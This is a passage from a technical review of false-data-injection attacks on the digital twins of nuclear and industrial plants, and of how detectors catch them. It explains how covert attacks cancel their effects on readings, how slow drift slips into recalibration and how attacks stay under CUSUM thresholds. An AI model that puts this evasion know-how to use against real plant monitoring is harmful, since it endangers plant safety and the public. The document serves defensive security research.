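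The extra flow meter also doesn't stop an attacker from raising the measured temperature rise and the power reading together. With a second flow meter and a second thermometer pair, every hidden attack needs at least three false readings. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for computing this minimum and treats it as a rough guide to how likely an attack is. In one example, a test grid with five generators, an attacker who tampered with one generator had to corrupt two to six other actuators, depending on the generator, to remain perfectly hidden. The generator that needed only two is the obvious place to add protection.

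To rule out all hidden errors, the defender has to protect enough readings to determine the whole state. If the attacker can't change those readings, Hc must be zero for each of them, so c must also be zero. This takes at least n protected readings, which is two for the heat balance but perhaps hundreds for a plant-wide twin. Few operators will protect that many, so it makes sense to start with the quantities that limit safe operation.

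### Nonlinear plants and imperfect models

Liu and colleagues used a linear approximation of the grid and caution that it becomes inaccurate in large networks, which may limit the attack. In the heat balance, the error from such an approximation mainly helps to detect large changes. An attacker using one would pair a 10% cut in flow with a 10% increase in temperature rise. The product is then 14.85 MW, a gap of 1%, far below the 5.2% threshold of the worked example. With changes of 30%, the product is 13.65 MW, and the 9% gap would usually raise an alarm. The gap grows with the square of the change and reaches the threshold at about 23%.

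So nonlinearity catches large, crude falsifications, but an attacker who uses the exact law leaves no gap at any size. For a nonlinear plant whose readings are h(x), the hidden change is

a = h(x + c) − h(x)

The attacker now has to know the current state x as well as the law, which adds little difficulty if they are already reading the plant's data.

Errors in the attacker's model have a similar effect. If the attacker's version of H is wrong by ΔH, the attack can change the unweighted residual by up to ‖ΔHc‖. Halving the attack halves this change, so an attacker with a poor model can stay hidden by making a smaller attack. Liu and colleagues show that attackers can also use the threshold's tolerance to introduce errors even when no attack would leave the residual unchanged.

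Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could get a good model of the plant. *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect someone who has only broken into a plant's network to have prior knowledge of the plant, and that watching it in steady operation reveals too little about how it responds to change. *Development of Defenses against False Data Injection Attacks for Nuclear Power Plants* (Li, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues, 2018), a Purdue University report for Sandia, argues that most of the know-how about reactors is in the open literature. It says attackers could estimate missing details from the plant's readings, then falsify data in ways that pass checks based on conservation laws.

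Their evidence comes from simulations, including a simplified model of reactor power, so it doesn't establish how well this would work on a real plant. But a digital twin makes the pessimistic view more plausible, because an attacker who steals a copy of the twin doesn't need to build a model.

### The covert attack on a control loop

An attacker who can also change commands to the plant can go further and move the plant itself while the readings appear normal. *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021) credits this covert attack to Smith. In a linear plant, the effect of a changed command simply adds to whatever the plant would have done anyway. An attacker with a model can calculate that effect and subtract it from the readings:

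reported reading = (y + Ga) − G′a

Here y is the reading without the attack, a is the change in the command, G is the plant's true response to that change, and G′ is the response that the attacker's model predicts. If the model is perfect, the reported reading is y.

Anand and colleagues describe covert attacks as provably undetectable when the attacker knows the system fully and can alter both commands and readings. The proof holds however good the detector is. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define an undetectable attack as one that every monitor of a given class misses. A covert attack meets this definition because the monitors receive the same data whether or not the attack is happening. *An Online Approach to Cyberattack Detection and Localization in Smart Grid* (2021) simulates a case where a standard residual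 test does not respond after a covert attack begins.

This attack is worse than misreporting a healthy plant. The twin still closely matches its data while the real plant diverges from both, and a physics check on those data finds nothing wrong. But the attack requires much more access. PUR-1's data diode, for example, would stop an intruder in the twin from attempting it.

As with false readings alone, the concealment depends on how closely the attacker's model matches the real plant (de Sá, Carmo and Machado, 2016, *Covert Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*). If a changed command warms the coolant by 11 K and the model predicts 10 K, the readings still show 1 K of unexplained warming. Whether the physics check flags this depends on its threshold.

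The attack is also possible in nonlinear plants. In *A Variational Autoencoder Framework for Robust, Physics-Informed Cyberattack Recognition*, Aftabi, Li and Ramanan (2023) describe a version in which the attacker replaces the readings with a simulator's output. Their detection method assumes that the attacker controls only one part of a power network and that sensors in the other parts still register the effects. They add that detection remains difficult because the most informative sensors are the ones under attack.

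The same reasoning applies within a nuclear plant, where extra heat from the core eventually shows up in the steam, the cooling water or the electrical output. A meter on the grid connection that sends its readings to the twin by a separate route could therefore reveal a change that the attacker has removed from every reading in the reactor building. However, it would respond late and only to fairly large changes.

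### Watermarks and noise fingerprints

If the attacker may know the physics as well as the defender does, the controller can add a watermark to its commands, which is a small random signal that the attacker doesn't know. The plant responds slightly to the watermark, so genuine readings carry a trace of it. Replayed readings carry the trace of an old watermark, so they fail a check for the current one.

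A weak watermark takes time to detect. If its effect on a reading is one tenth of the noise, a comparison over N independent readings separates it from the noise by about 0.1 × √N standard deviations. Reaching three standard deviations takes 900 readings, or 15 minutes at one a second. Doubling the watermark's strength cuts this to under four minutes but disturbs the plant twice as much. Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), in *Grounds for Suspicion*, warn that this loss of control performance may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems.

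This kind of watermark doesn't stop a covert attack. The attacker doesn't need to know the watermark, only to let the watermarked command through, add the change a to it, and subtract the effect of a from the readings. The readings then still carry the right watermark.

A multiplicative watermark can help expose an attacker who hides a physical change by subtracting its effect from the readings. The sensor passes its signal through a secret filter, and the receiver reverses it. If the filter multiplies by 1.5, an attacker who has warmed the coolant by 10 K and subtracts 10 from the transmitted value leaves (1.5 × 10 − 10)/1.5 = 3.3 K of the warming visible after the receiver divides by 1.5. The subtraction is too small because the attacker's model doesn't include the filter. A constant factor would be easy to work out, so a practical filter has to keep changing. It also has to sit inside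 the sensor, before any point the attacker can reach, which probably means new electronics.

Noise fingerprinting can identify a sensor without an added signal, because tiny manufacturing imperfections make sensors of the same type differ slightly in their noise. Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017), in *NoiSense*, tested 44 sensors of six types in water treatment and distribution systems, and identified individual sensors with up to 97% accuracy. They report that the method can detect replaced sensors and some physical spoofing, and they built a challenge-response protocol on it to detect cyberattacks.

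The 97% is the best-case rate for recognising sensors, not a rate of detecting attacks. If the other 3% were genuine sensors that the test failed to recognise, one round of checks on all 44 would wrongly reject about one. A fingerprint should reveal readings that an attacker has invented from scratch, but it would miss 10 kg/s being subtracted from every genuine flow reading, because that leaves the noise unchanged. Replayed readings also keep the sensor's own noise, so a fingerprint needs a fresh challenge to expose them.

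### Covert cognizance

Hany Abdel-Khalik's group at Purdue has developed a defence meant for the hardest case, an insider who has an accurate model of the plant. *Covert Cognizance* (Sundaram and Abdel-Khalik, 2021) presented the method, and a page of the same name from CERIAS, Purdue's cybersecurity research centre, describes how it is meant to work. The method hides information about the plant's past behaviour in its sensor and actuator signals. For example, it might store a record of the core's inlet and outlet temperatures in tiny variations of a steam generator's water-level signal. An attacker who falsified the temperatures would then also have to find and correct the hidden record.

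The signatures lie in what the group calls the non-observable space, the variations that don't affect how the plant runs. Random noise from the plant's hardware determines their form, so they never repeat. According to Purdue University's *Purdue researchers create ‘self-aware’ algorithm to ward off hacking attempts* (2021), not even an insider could predict them, and the system would immediately detect and reject false data from an attacker with a perfect copy of its model. CERIAS goes further, promising that any falsification destroys the hidden information, that the plant can recover the true values, and that the method is as secure as a one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break without its random key.

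The published validation tests only whether an attacker could find the signatures. Sundaram and Abdel-Khalik trained a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network suited to sequences, on many labelled examples of signals from a simulated reactor, with and without signatures. A real attacker probably wouldn't have such labels. If the two kinds of signal are indistinguishable and equally common, the network can only guess, and its expected accuracy is 50%.

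That is a sensible test of concealment, and the labels make it demanding. But a different kind of network might still find the signature, just as image defences that masked their gradients withstood one attack and failed against the next. The test also doesn't measure how often the method catches falsified readings or raises false alarms in a working plant, and neither CERIAS nor the university's article gives a figure for either.

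The comparison with a one-time pad doesn't establish that falsifying a reading would destroy its signature, because a one-time pad keeps a message secret but doesn't protect it from alteration. An attacker who flips one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted message, even without being able to read either. Falsification destroys a signature only if the signature depends on the reading it protects. If the signature were merely added to the reading, an attacker could shift the reading by 10 units and leave the signature intact.

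If a device adds the signature just after the sensor, a sensor that someone has miscalibrated will produce a false reading with a valid signature. A conventional authentication code attached to each message would also detect changes made after that point, and cryptographers have studied such codes for decades. Covert cognizance would have to offer something more, such as the recovery of lost data, to justify its complexity. Sundaram, Abdel-Khalik and Roberson (2022), in *Data recovery via covert cognizance for unattended operational resilience*, propose using it to recover data in small reactors that run without staff on site.

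All the evidence so far comes from the method's developers. Sundaram and Abdel-Khalik co-wrote all six papers that CERIAS lists. They also have a commercial interest, since the method is patented and they have started a company, Covert Defenses, to explore selling it. In 2021 the group was still planning software for test beds with real sensors and actuators, and no independent test seems to have appeared since.

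The group's earlier report for Sandia gives the best argument for trying randomised changes to the signals. Li and colleagues expect passive signatures, which use only sensor data and known physics, to fail because attackers have both. They expect randomised changes to hold up better, even against an attacker who knows the strategy. But they are inconsistent about secrecy, because they reject security by obscurity on the grounds that most breaches involve insiders, and then say that passive signatures can work if their mathematical definition stays obscure.

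### Warning before an undetected attack can do damage

Azzam and colleagues instead accept that some attacks will escape detection, and calculate the largest error an attacker could cause without triggering an unusual number of alarms. Allowing for that error, the plant's true state could be anywhere in a region centred on the twin's estimate. If the region includes an unsafe state, the operator gets a warning.

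Suppose a twin estimates the liquid in a vessel at 19 m³ and the safe limit is 21.3 m³. If an undetected attack could make the estimate wrong by at most 2 m³, the true volume is no more than 21 m³ and the vessel is safe whatever the attacker has done. If the error could be 2.5 m³, the true volume might already be 21.5 m³, which is above the limit.

Such a limit exists because a twin that follows the plant over time compares each reading with a prediction from earlier ones. An attacker can therefore shift the estimate only a little at each step. Let b be the largest undetected shift per step and A the fraction of an existing error that remains after one step. The error can then never exceed

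b / (1 − A)

With b = 0.1 °C, the limit is 1 °C if A = 0.9 and 10 °C if A = 0.99. If A = 1, as in a tank that keeps whatever flows into it, there is no limit, and only an independent measurement can help. Azzam and colleagues assume a stable plant, which excludes this case.

Their calculation handles many variables at once. It represents the possible errors as an ellipsoid and moves this along the plant's predicted path for the next 15 minutes. The warning level depends on how much of the ellipsoid lies in the unsafe region and how soon it gets there:

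suspicion = (unsafe share of the ellipsoid's volume) / (1 + steps until it reaches the unsafe region)

If half the ellipsoid becomes unsafe in four steps, the score is 0.5/5 = 0.1.

The group tested this on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant with two slow attacks on sensor readings. In the first, the reactor overflowed about 37 hours after the attack began, and the method gave its high-level warning 19 hours before that. The ordinary residual test had raised no alarm by then. The second attack raised the pressure too high while the plant was changing its operating conditions. It caused damage after 18 hours, and the high-level warning came 13 hours before that.

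These are long lead times, but the method also warns when nothing is wrong. In the first run, a low-level warning was active for most of the time before the attack started. The ellipsoid is one likely cause, since Anand and colleagues note that such approximations can be much larger than the true set of possible errors. Azzam and colleagues suggest treating low-level warnings as a cue to collect more data, perhaps periodically. Operators would probably learn to ignore a warning that is nearly always on. Two runs are also too few to show how often false high-level warnings would occur over months of normal operation.

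The calculation may be more useful before a plant runs than during operation. Engineers could use it to decide how far from a limit to operate, or which sensor to protect to reduce the possible error. But the published version covers only false sensor readings in a plant that a linear model describes well. A covert attacker who also changes commands could push the plant past the calculated limit without affecting the residual.

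### What each guarantee depends on

Watermarks, secret filters and covert cognizance all depend on a secret, so they can work even against an attacker who knows the physics perfectly. They fail if the attacker learns the secret or takes over the device that applies or checks it. This is a serious weakness against insiders, whom covert cognizance is meant to stop. Hardware noise makes the signature hard to predict, but an attacker who controls the checking software doesn't need to predict it.

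A protected sensor remains useful even when the attacker knows everything, including the defence. The protection is physical, so an engineer can check it fairly easily by tracing the cable to see whether it shares a gateway with the readings the sensor is supposed to verify. However, each sensor protects only the quantities it constrains. An extra flow meter exposes a false flow reading, but not a false temperature rise paired with a matching false power reading.

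Limiting the damage an attack can do requires neither a secret nor a complete set of protected sensors, but the calculated limit depends on the accuracy of the model and of the assumptions about which signals the attacker can alter. For a reactor, it is probably best to protect the few measurements that determine the safety-critical quantities first, then calculate how much damage an undetected error in the others could do. Secrets in the signals can make an attack harder, but on present evidence no plant should rely on them alone.

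## How well does continuous output validation detect attacks?

Output validation can detect false readings that satisfy every conservation law but are unusual for a particular plant. Most of its methods learn what is normal from records, so engineers can apply them to equipment for which they have no good equations. But normal operation also varies, so genuine readings can look suspicious.

### Limits and cumulative sums

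The simplest test is a fixed limit on each value. On Georgia Tech's plant simulator, Do and colleagues changed a cooling-water temperature from about 14.8 °C to 200 °C, and the twin displayed the sensor in bright red. Almost any limit would catch a change that large. But *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) points out that fixed limits give little or no protection against an attacker who reports ordinary values while the plant moves away from them.

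A limit on the residual is stricter, because it follows the plant's current condition. A common choice is three standard deviations, which still lets through a small error that lasts. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) catches such errors by adding up small deviations in the same direction:

C(new) = max(0, C(old) + z − k)

Here z is the latest residual in standard deviations, and k is an allowance subtracted at each step so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. An alarm sounds when C exceeds a threshold h. A second sum does the same for downward errors.

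In this invented series, k is 0.5 and h is 5. The first three readings are genuine, and an attacker adds one standard deviation to each reading from the fourth onwards.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

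No residual comes near 3, but the sum passes 5 at the eleventh reading. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, a CUSUM with these settings takes about 10 readings on average to catch a shift of this size, while a three-sigma limit takes about 44. The CUSUM also raises slightly fewer false alarms, one in about 465 readings compared with one in 370 for the three-sigma limit. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) makes the general point that tests with a memory have an advantage against small, persistent attacks.

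An attacker who knows the CUSUM's settings can still stay below its threshold. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) shows this for electricity networks, where the attacker also needs to know the current value of the sum. But the CUSUM restricts such an attacker much more than a three-sigma limit does. An attacker with full control of the residual could hold it just under 3 indefinitely against the three-sigma limit, but could only sustain an average of 0.5 against this CUSUM.

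Slow drift is harder to stop, because a twin that forecasts a quantity from its own recent readings will follow the drift. If the twin corrects its estimate with a gain of 0.3 and the false reading climbs by 0.03 standard deviations with each reading, the estimate trails by only 0.03/0.3 = 0.1 standard deviations, well below k. The CUSUM would then alarm about once in 350 readings instead of once in 465, a change that few operators would notice. After 1,000 readings, the reported value would be wrong by 30 standard deviations.

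CUSUM is a change-point detection method, which means it looks for the moment when a signal's statistics shift. Other methods of this kind compare the average or variance in a recent window with earlier values, and they work best on abrupt changes.

### Detectors that learn normal behaviour

A forecasting detector uses a model trained on normal records to predict the next readings from the last few minutes of data, and flags large errors. It can use many signals at once, so it may detect a false power reading that doesn't match the preceding control-rod movements. However, the error can stay small if the attacker also falsifies the forecast's inputs.

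A correlation detector measures how signals normally move together and flags departures from that pattern. It can miss attacks that add a constant to a signal or multiply it by a positive constant, because neither change affects the signal's correlation with other signals. If a thermometer suddenly reads 10 °C too high, the correlation is disturbed only while the jump is inside the time window used to calculate it. During steady operation, the signals hardly move, so their correlations reflect little more than noise.

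An autoencoder compresses all the readings into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the readings from them. For example, a simple one might compress the readings from two thermometers in the same pipe to their average. Readings of 300 and 300 °C come back exactly. Readings of 300 and 310 °C come back as 305 and 305, and the error of 5 °C on each reveals the disagreement. If both thermometers falsely read 310 °C, the readings come back exactly, so there is no error to detect. Autoencoders can also be too flexible. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) reports that deep-learning detectors often over-generalise, treating subtle falsifications within the normal range as normal data.

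Engineers can combine these methods. In *Digital Twin Degradation*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) scored a twin's forecasting errors over several time horizons and fed the scores into a CUSUM. They tested this on three non-nuclear data sets, from the SWaT water-treatment test bed, the HAI industrial control test bed and BATADAL, a simulated water network. The combined method detected 35 of 35 attacks on SWaT, 48 of 50 on HAI and 2 of 5 on BATADAL. A false alarm began in 1.38%, 0.48% and 0.50% of normal time steps, respectively.

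When Kampourakis and colleagues delayed the twin's data by ten steps, detection improved to 49 of 50 attacks on HAI and 4 of 5 on BATADAL. They suggest that a degraded twin can make attacks more visible, but their settings point to the frequency of alarms as the explanation. The detector holds each alarm for 10 steps and then blocks new ones for 50, so alarms can start at most once in 60 steps, or 1.67% of the time. With delayed data, the false-alarm rate was 1.67% on both data sets, so the detector was probably alarming as often as it could. Because one alarm at any point during an attack counts as a detection, a detector alarming at that pace would catch every attack longer than 60 steps, whatever the data.

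The HAI result on undelayed data is much more convincing. The detector caught attacks after 28 steps on average, while false alarms started about once in 208 steps, so the detections can't easily be explained by chance. Even so, at one reading a second, that false alarm rate (0.48%) would mean about 17 false alarms an hour.

### Argonne's 243 experiments

The broadest comparison for nuclear equipment comes from Argonne's sodium loop. In September 2025, Blakely and colleagues reported testing four detectors, one from each family, on 12 attack scenarios at five levels of severity. They did 243 runs in total, including three baseline runs.

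The loop has about 11,900 data points, from which the group chose 214 that the attacks would alter or that were physically related to them. It averaged the readings over 30-second steps and trained the detectors on 30 days of normal operation. It then altered copies of several hours of later records, so it knew exactly what each reading should have been. The group had first built a system to do this on live data, but database queries were too slow, so it switched to stored files. The results therefore show how well the detectors separate altered records from clean ones, but not how well they perform in continuous service.

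The scenarios included drifting sensors, oscillating flow readings, delayed or replayed data, false valve positions and coordinated changes to several thermometers. Severity ranged from 1% to 100% of the maximum the group set for each scenario. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack reading higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

| Method | Mean AUC | Median | Lowest | Highest |
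| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change-point detection | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.219 | 1.000 |
| Forecasting error | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.568 | 0.823 |
| Broken correlations | 0.621 | 0.689 | 0.000 | 0.823 |
| Autoencoder | 0.580 | 0.659 | 0.091 | 0.920 |

On average, three of the four methods scored only modestly above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Change-point detection, the simplest method, did best in 10 of the 12 scenarios. Part of its lead may come from using all the training data. The other three were trained only on periods when many sensors were changing, which left out 80% to 90% of steady operation.

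A coordinated attack on several sites was the easiest scenario to detect, with a mean AUC of 0.739 over the four methods. Argonne has only one such loop, so the group simulated the other sites with copies of its data. The hardest scenario, with a mean AUC of 0.592, was what the group calls precision trust decay, which rounds the readings to fewer decimal places and adds random noise. The change-point detector scored below 0.5 on this scenario, meaning it rated the clean data as more suspicious than the altered data. Rounding removes the small fluctuations the detector measures, so the altered signal varies unusually little. A test that also flags too little variation should catch this version.

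Attack severity made surprisingly little difference to detection. The correlation between severity and AUC ranged from −0.280 for one scenario to 0.249 for another. Blakely and colleagues suggest that some attacks may camouflage themselves better as they grow stronger, but the data can't support that. Each correlation rests on about 20 runs (five severities and four methods), so any value between about −0.44 and 0.44 is consistent with no relationship. They also suggest, more plausibly, that the detectors respond to an attack once it crosses some threshold, and that most of the severity steps didn't cross one.

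The group labelled every moment in an altered record as an attack, which may also have lowered the scores. If an attack changed the readings only half the time, even a perfect detector would score 1 on that half and 0.5 on the rest, for an AUC of 0.75.

A modest falsification of a single sensor is also harder to detect in a large network, because the change-point score at each moment is the highest among all the sensors. If 214 sensors have independent, normally distributed noise, at least one is more than three standard deviations from its average 44% of the time, so the falsification can easily go undetected. Averaging the errors would be worse, because one false reading would have a weight of only 1/214.

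Blakely and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound because they did little tuning of the detectors. They did not tune the attacks either. None of the 12 scenarios involved searching for changes that a particular detector would miss, and exercises with live attackers are listed as future work. The rounding attack, which the report presents as a sophisticated evasion, was a fixed alteration that happened to exploit a weakness. Better-tuned detectors would probably raise the scores and adaptive attackers would lower them, so 0.785 is neither a lower nor an upper bound on performance against a capable opponent.

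### False shutdowns and replays at PUR-1

Purdue researchers got much better results with data from their own reactor, PUR-1. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) used 265,000 seconds of operation recorded between August 2022 and June 2023. They trained a neural network on normal records of eight signals to predict the neutron count five seconds ahead. The detector averages the prediction error over the last five seconds to catch sudden changes and over the last 60 seconds to catch smaller ones.

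The simulated attack made the reactor appear to have shut down while it was still at high power. It falsified one, two or five of the eight signals at once, using readings from real shutdowns. The controls were 9 rapid power changes and 11 real emergency shutdowns, which a crude detector might mistake for attacks.

The detector classified about 93% of seconds correctly in all three attack sets and flagged less than 1% of seconds in the normal ones. About two thirds of the seconds in the attack sets were genuine, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 66% on them. The detector flagged 81% of the falsified seconds, which is a more informative measure than overall accuracy. Most of the misses came at the start of each attack, before the false power began to fall. Once it did, the detector caught every false shutdown.

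Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, tested the opposite deception, in which an attacker hides a reactor shutdown. For 100 seconds during a shutdown, they replaced one to six of nine signals with old readings from steady operation. They used an autoencoder trained on 47 complete operating cycles and 24 shutdown records to detect the replayed readings. With an error threshold of 0.15, it classified 96% to 98% of seconds correctly in the attack sets and 97% in normal operation.

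Raising the alarm threshold from 0.15 to 0.2 cut accuracy on the single-signal replay from 96% to 88%. Each record lasts about 800 seconds, so a detector that never alarmed would score almost the same, 87.5%. With two or more replayed signals, accuracy at 0.2 stayed at 97% or higher. The group could see the attack results when it chose 0.15, but engineers at a plant would have to set the threshold from normal data alone. All 24 shutdown records were also used for training or validation, so the model may have already learned the shutdown that was altered.

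### Finding the altered signals

Both groups used Shapley values to find which signals were false. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors. Suppose a detector's error is 10 with signals A and B as reported. Replacing B with its expected values lowers the error to 6, replacing A lowers it to 2, and replacing both lowers it to 0. Signal A therefore adds 6 to the error when B is replaced and 8 when B is left as reported, so its Shapley value is the average, 7. B adds 2 or 4 in the same way, so its value is 3. The two values add up to the full error of 10, and A accounts for most of it.

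The result depends on which values are treated as expected. The standard method uses a long-run average, but a sudden jump to average power would itself be abnormal for a reactor. Dahm and colleagues therefore used the current power level with no rod movement, and Vasili and colleagues used the normal course of a shutdown. With the shutdown baseline, the autoencoder system identified between 95% and 99% of the duration of each replayed signal, but only because it had the correct course of the shutdown for comparison. With that information, subtracting the expected signal from the reported one might locate the replay nearly as well.

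The Shapley values are harder to interpret for the false shutdowns. The falsified signals had negative Shapley values because they agreed with the false neutron count and reduced the error, while the genuine signals had values near zero. Dahm and colleagues added simple rules that are easier for an operator to follow. These compare the neutron count with its reported rate of change, that rate with rod movement, and rod movement with rod position.

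When only the neutron count was false, every flagged reading broke the first rule. When the rate of change was false as well, 24.5% of flagged readings broke the rule about rod movement. With five false signals, 94% broke the rule about rod position. In normal operation, at most 0.8% of the readings checked against any rule broke it. The group classifies two violations in a row as an attack and says equipment failure can't cause them. That claim is too strong, since a stuck rod-position sensor would break the same rule, and none of the test sets included a failed sensor.

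In both studies, the signals that show whether each rod is moving stayed genuine, so the detectors could compare them with the false readings, much as a heat balance can use a protected flow meter. Both groups assumed that the attacker had access to the reactor's network, and Dahm and colleagues stated that the attacker knew nothing about the detector. An attacker who also falsified the movement signals to match the false readings would have removed the main contradiction.

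### Why Purdue's detectors did better than Argonne's

The difference in measures explains only part of the gap. A detector that flags 81% of falsified seconds and 1% of normal ones probably has an AUC of about 0.9 or more, well above Argonne's best average.

Most of the difference probably comes from the attacks. A shutdown takes a reactor from high power to almost none within seconds, so faking or hiding a shutdown creates a very large contradiction with the untouched signals. Argonne's mildest attacks changed readings by only about 1%. The Purdue groups also chose eight or nine closely related signals from more than 2,000 and built each detector for one kind of event, while Argonne applied largely untuned detectors to 214 sensors and many kinds of attack.

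Neither set of results applies directly to a power plant. The Purdue figures show how well a specialised detector can perform against a large, sudden falsification when some related signals remain genuine. The Argonne figures are a better guide to general monitoring of a large system, where nobody knows in advance which signal an attacker will alter or how.

### What a small false-alarm rate means in a year

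Because a validator runs continuously, even a false-alarm rate below 1% can produce many false alarms. One test a minute adds up to 525,600 tests a year. If 0.1% of tests on normal data give a false alarm, the plant gets about 526 false alarms a year, or ten a week. Most years will have no attack, so every alarm will be false. In a year with one attack that the detector catches, only 1 in 527 alarms, or about 0.2%, will be real.

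At this pace, keeping to one false alarm a year requires a rate of about 0.0002% per test. None of the detectors described so far comes close. In normal operation at PUR-1, the forecasting detector flagged 0.8% of seconds, or about 29 an hour, and the autoencoder flagged about 108 an hour. Flagged seconds often come in clusters, so operators would get fewer separate alarms, but still too many. Argonne set its two neural-network detectors to flag errors above the 85th percentile of those in training. With a reading every 30 seconds, this threshold would flag about 430 normal readings a day.

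A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses many more attacks. If normal and attack scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.785 puts their averages about 1.1 standard deviations apart. A threshold that only 5% of normal readings exceed would then catch about 30% of attack readings, while one that only 0.1% exceed would catch about 2%.

A validator can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged readings in a row. If it falsely flags 1% of readings independently, three in a row will occur by chance about once in a million tests. At one test a minute, that is about one false alarm every two years. As with the heat balance, though, the errors are rarely independent. A pump replacement or an unusual startup can look abnormal for an hour, and then 60 tests in a row are wrong for the same reason. Recording planned work so that the validator can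 allow for it should help, though an attacker might choose to attack during that work.

### A twin that learns from its own readings

Even a well-set threshold goes out of date as the plant ages, because heat exchangers foul, pumps wear and sensors lose their calibration. Theos and colleagues found such calibration drift in PUR-1's records, and they require nuclear twins to be easy for engineers to recalibrate as the reactor changes. Easy recalibration also lets a patient attacker work false readings into the twin's baseline for normal operation.

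Suppose fouling raises a temperature by 0.02 °C a week, and the validator alarms when a reading is more than 0.5 °C from the twin's prediction. If engineers never update the twin, the validator will begin to alarm after about 25 weeks from normal ageing alone. Recalibrating the twin every week keeps the gap from exceeding 0.02 °C.

If an attacker adds another 0.1 °C each week, the updated twin has a gap of 0.12 °C before each recalibration and raises no alarm. After a year, the reading is wrong by 5.2 °C. The frozen twin would raise an alarm in the fifth week, but it would eventually have done so without an attack, so operators might dismiss the warning as ageing.

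Keeping both twins would be a sensible compromise. The updated one follows the plant, while the frozen one shows how far the baseline has moved since engineers last checked it against a trusted instrument. In this example, the baseline shifts by 6.2 °C in a year, of which fouling should account for about 1 °C. Limiting the total correction as well as each weekly step would stop the attack early, but would still let through a falsification small enough to pass for ordinary wear.

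No published test seems to have measured how well a nuclear twin resists falsified data during recalibration. Kampourakis and colleagues leave changes in the model's accuracy over time to future work. Researchers trained both PUR-1 detectors and Argonne's on records they treated as genuine. A plant that retrains its validator every few months would need a way to establish that the new records are genuine.

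### Fault, weather or attack?

An alarm is useful only if the operator can decide what to do about it. The oilfield simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues is the best available study of that decision, though it used neither a reactor nor real data. Its detector examined data in six-hour windows and raised an alarm only after two suspicious windows in a row, which kept false alarms to 0.027 a day, or about ten a year. The detector still caught every attack in the main tests, but it often got the cause wrong at first.

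The study also compared a physical twin with a learned twin that predicted each sensor from all the others. The learned twin scored 0.77 for identifying the cause, and the physical twin scored 0.82. Adding the learned twin to the physical one brought no measurable improvement. The physical twin uses the same simple equations as the simulated wells, an advantage it might not have in a real plant. Even so, the result suggests using physical relations wherever good ones exist and learned detectors elsewhere.

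Because the first diagnosis is so often wrong, acting on the most likely cause can be a mistake. Suppose the system gives a 50% chance of a sensor fault, 30% of an attack and 20% of a weather effect. The researchers assign a cost of 1 to sending maintenance for a fault, 4 for a weather effect and 50 for an attack, because the attack would continue. The expected cost of sending maintenance is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 4 = 16.3

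By the same calculation, the expected loss is 5.8 for treating the alarm as an attack and 3.9 for asking an analyst to investigate. Asking the analyst is the best choice even though a fault is the most likely explanation.

Over the whole test, always acting on the most likely cause cost 8.8 per case, about twice as much as treating every alarm as an attack. Allowing analyst review reduced the cost to 3.2, and waiting six hours before deciding reduced it to 2.6. The costs are the researchers' own estimates, but some version of their method had the lowest cost in each of the 144 combinations of costs and attack rates they tried. The method relies heavily on people, since more than half of all real problems went to an analyst. The calculation also assigns no cost to the delay, although six hours could be far too long in a reactor.

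The most demanding test used an attacker who knew the twin's equations and altered seven sensors together to keep the physical residuals close to zero. The system detected this attacker in 45 of 100 cases, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Aljumaily and colleagues attribute this mostly to a flaw in the attack, which ignored the time the wells take to warm up and cool down. They did not test an attacker who had corrected the flaw or who could watch the detector's responses.

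The system identified this attacker's activity as an attack in only 2% of cases. In nearly all the others, it raised no alarm or gave the wrong cause. An operator who trusted the wrong diagnosis would have sent a technician to repair a working sensor.

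## Do the three defences add up when combined?

The usual argument for combining defences is that a second may stop an attacker who gets past the first. The gain depends on how often the defences miss the same attack, and testing each one alone can't measure that.

### One reading through the whole chain

Suppose the core from the earlier examples produces 15 MW and warms 100 kg/s of coolant by 30 K. An attacker slowly raises the flow reading to 110 kg/s, and the twin predicts the coolant's temperature rise from that reading and the reactor power.

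An input screen first compares the reading with a permitted range, the sensor's recent values and the other inputs. The screen should catch crude falsifications, dead sensors and impossible combinations, such as a spike in an otherwise smooth heat profile. It would probably accept this reading, because real flow can rise by 10% over an hour.

The adversarially trained model then predicts a temperature rise of 27.3 K, which would be right if the flow were 110 kg/s. Its training limits the errors that small or impossible changes in the readings can cause, but not the effect of a false reading that describes a possible plant state. The model also never raises an alarm, so the chain has only three tests: the input screen, the physics check and output validation.

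The physics check uses an instrument that the prediction didn't use. The measured temperature rise is still 30 K, which at 110 kg/s implies 16.5 MW. The power detector reads 15 MW, and the 10% gap is about twice the alarm threshold. The check detects readings that contradict each other, so it raises no alarm if the attacker also lowers the measured rise to 27.3 K, which is consistent with 15 MW.

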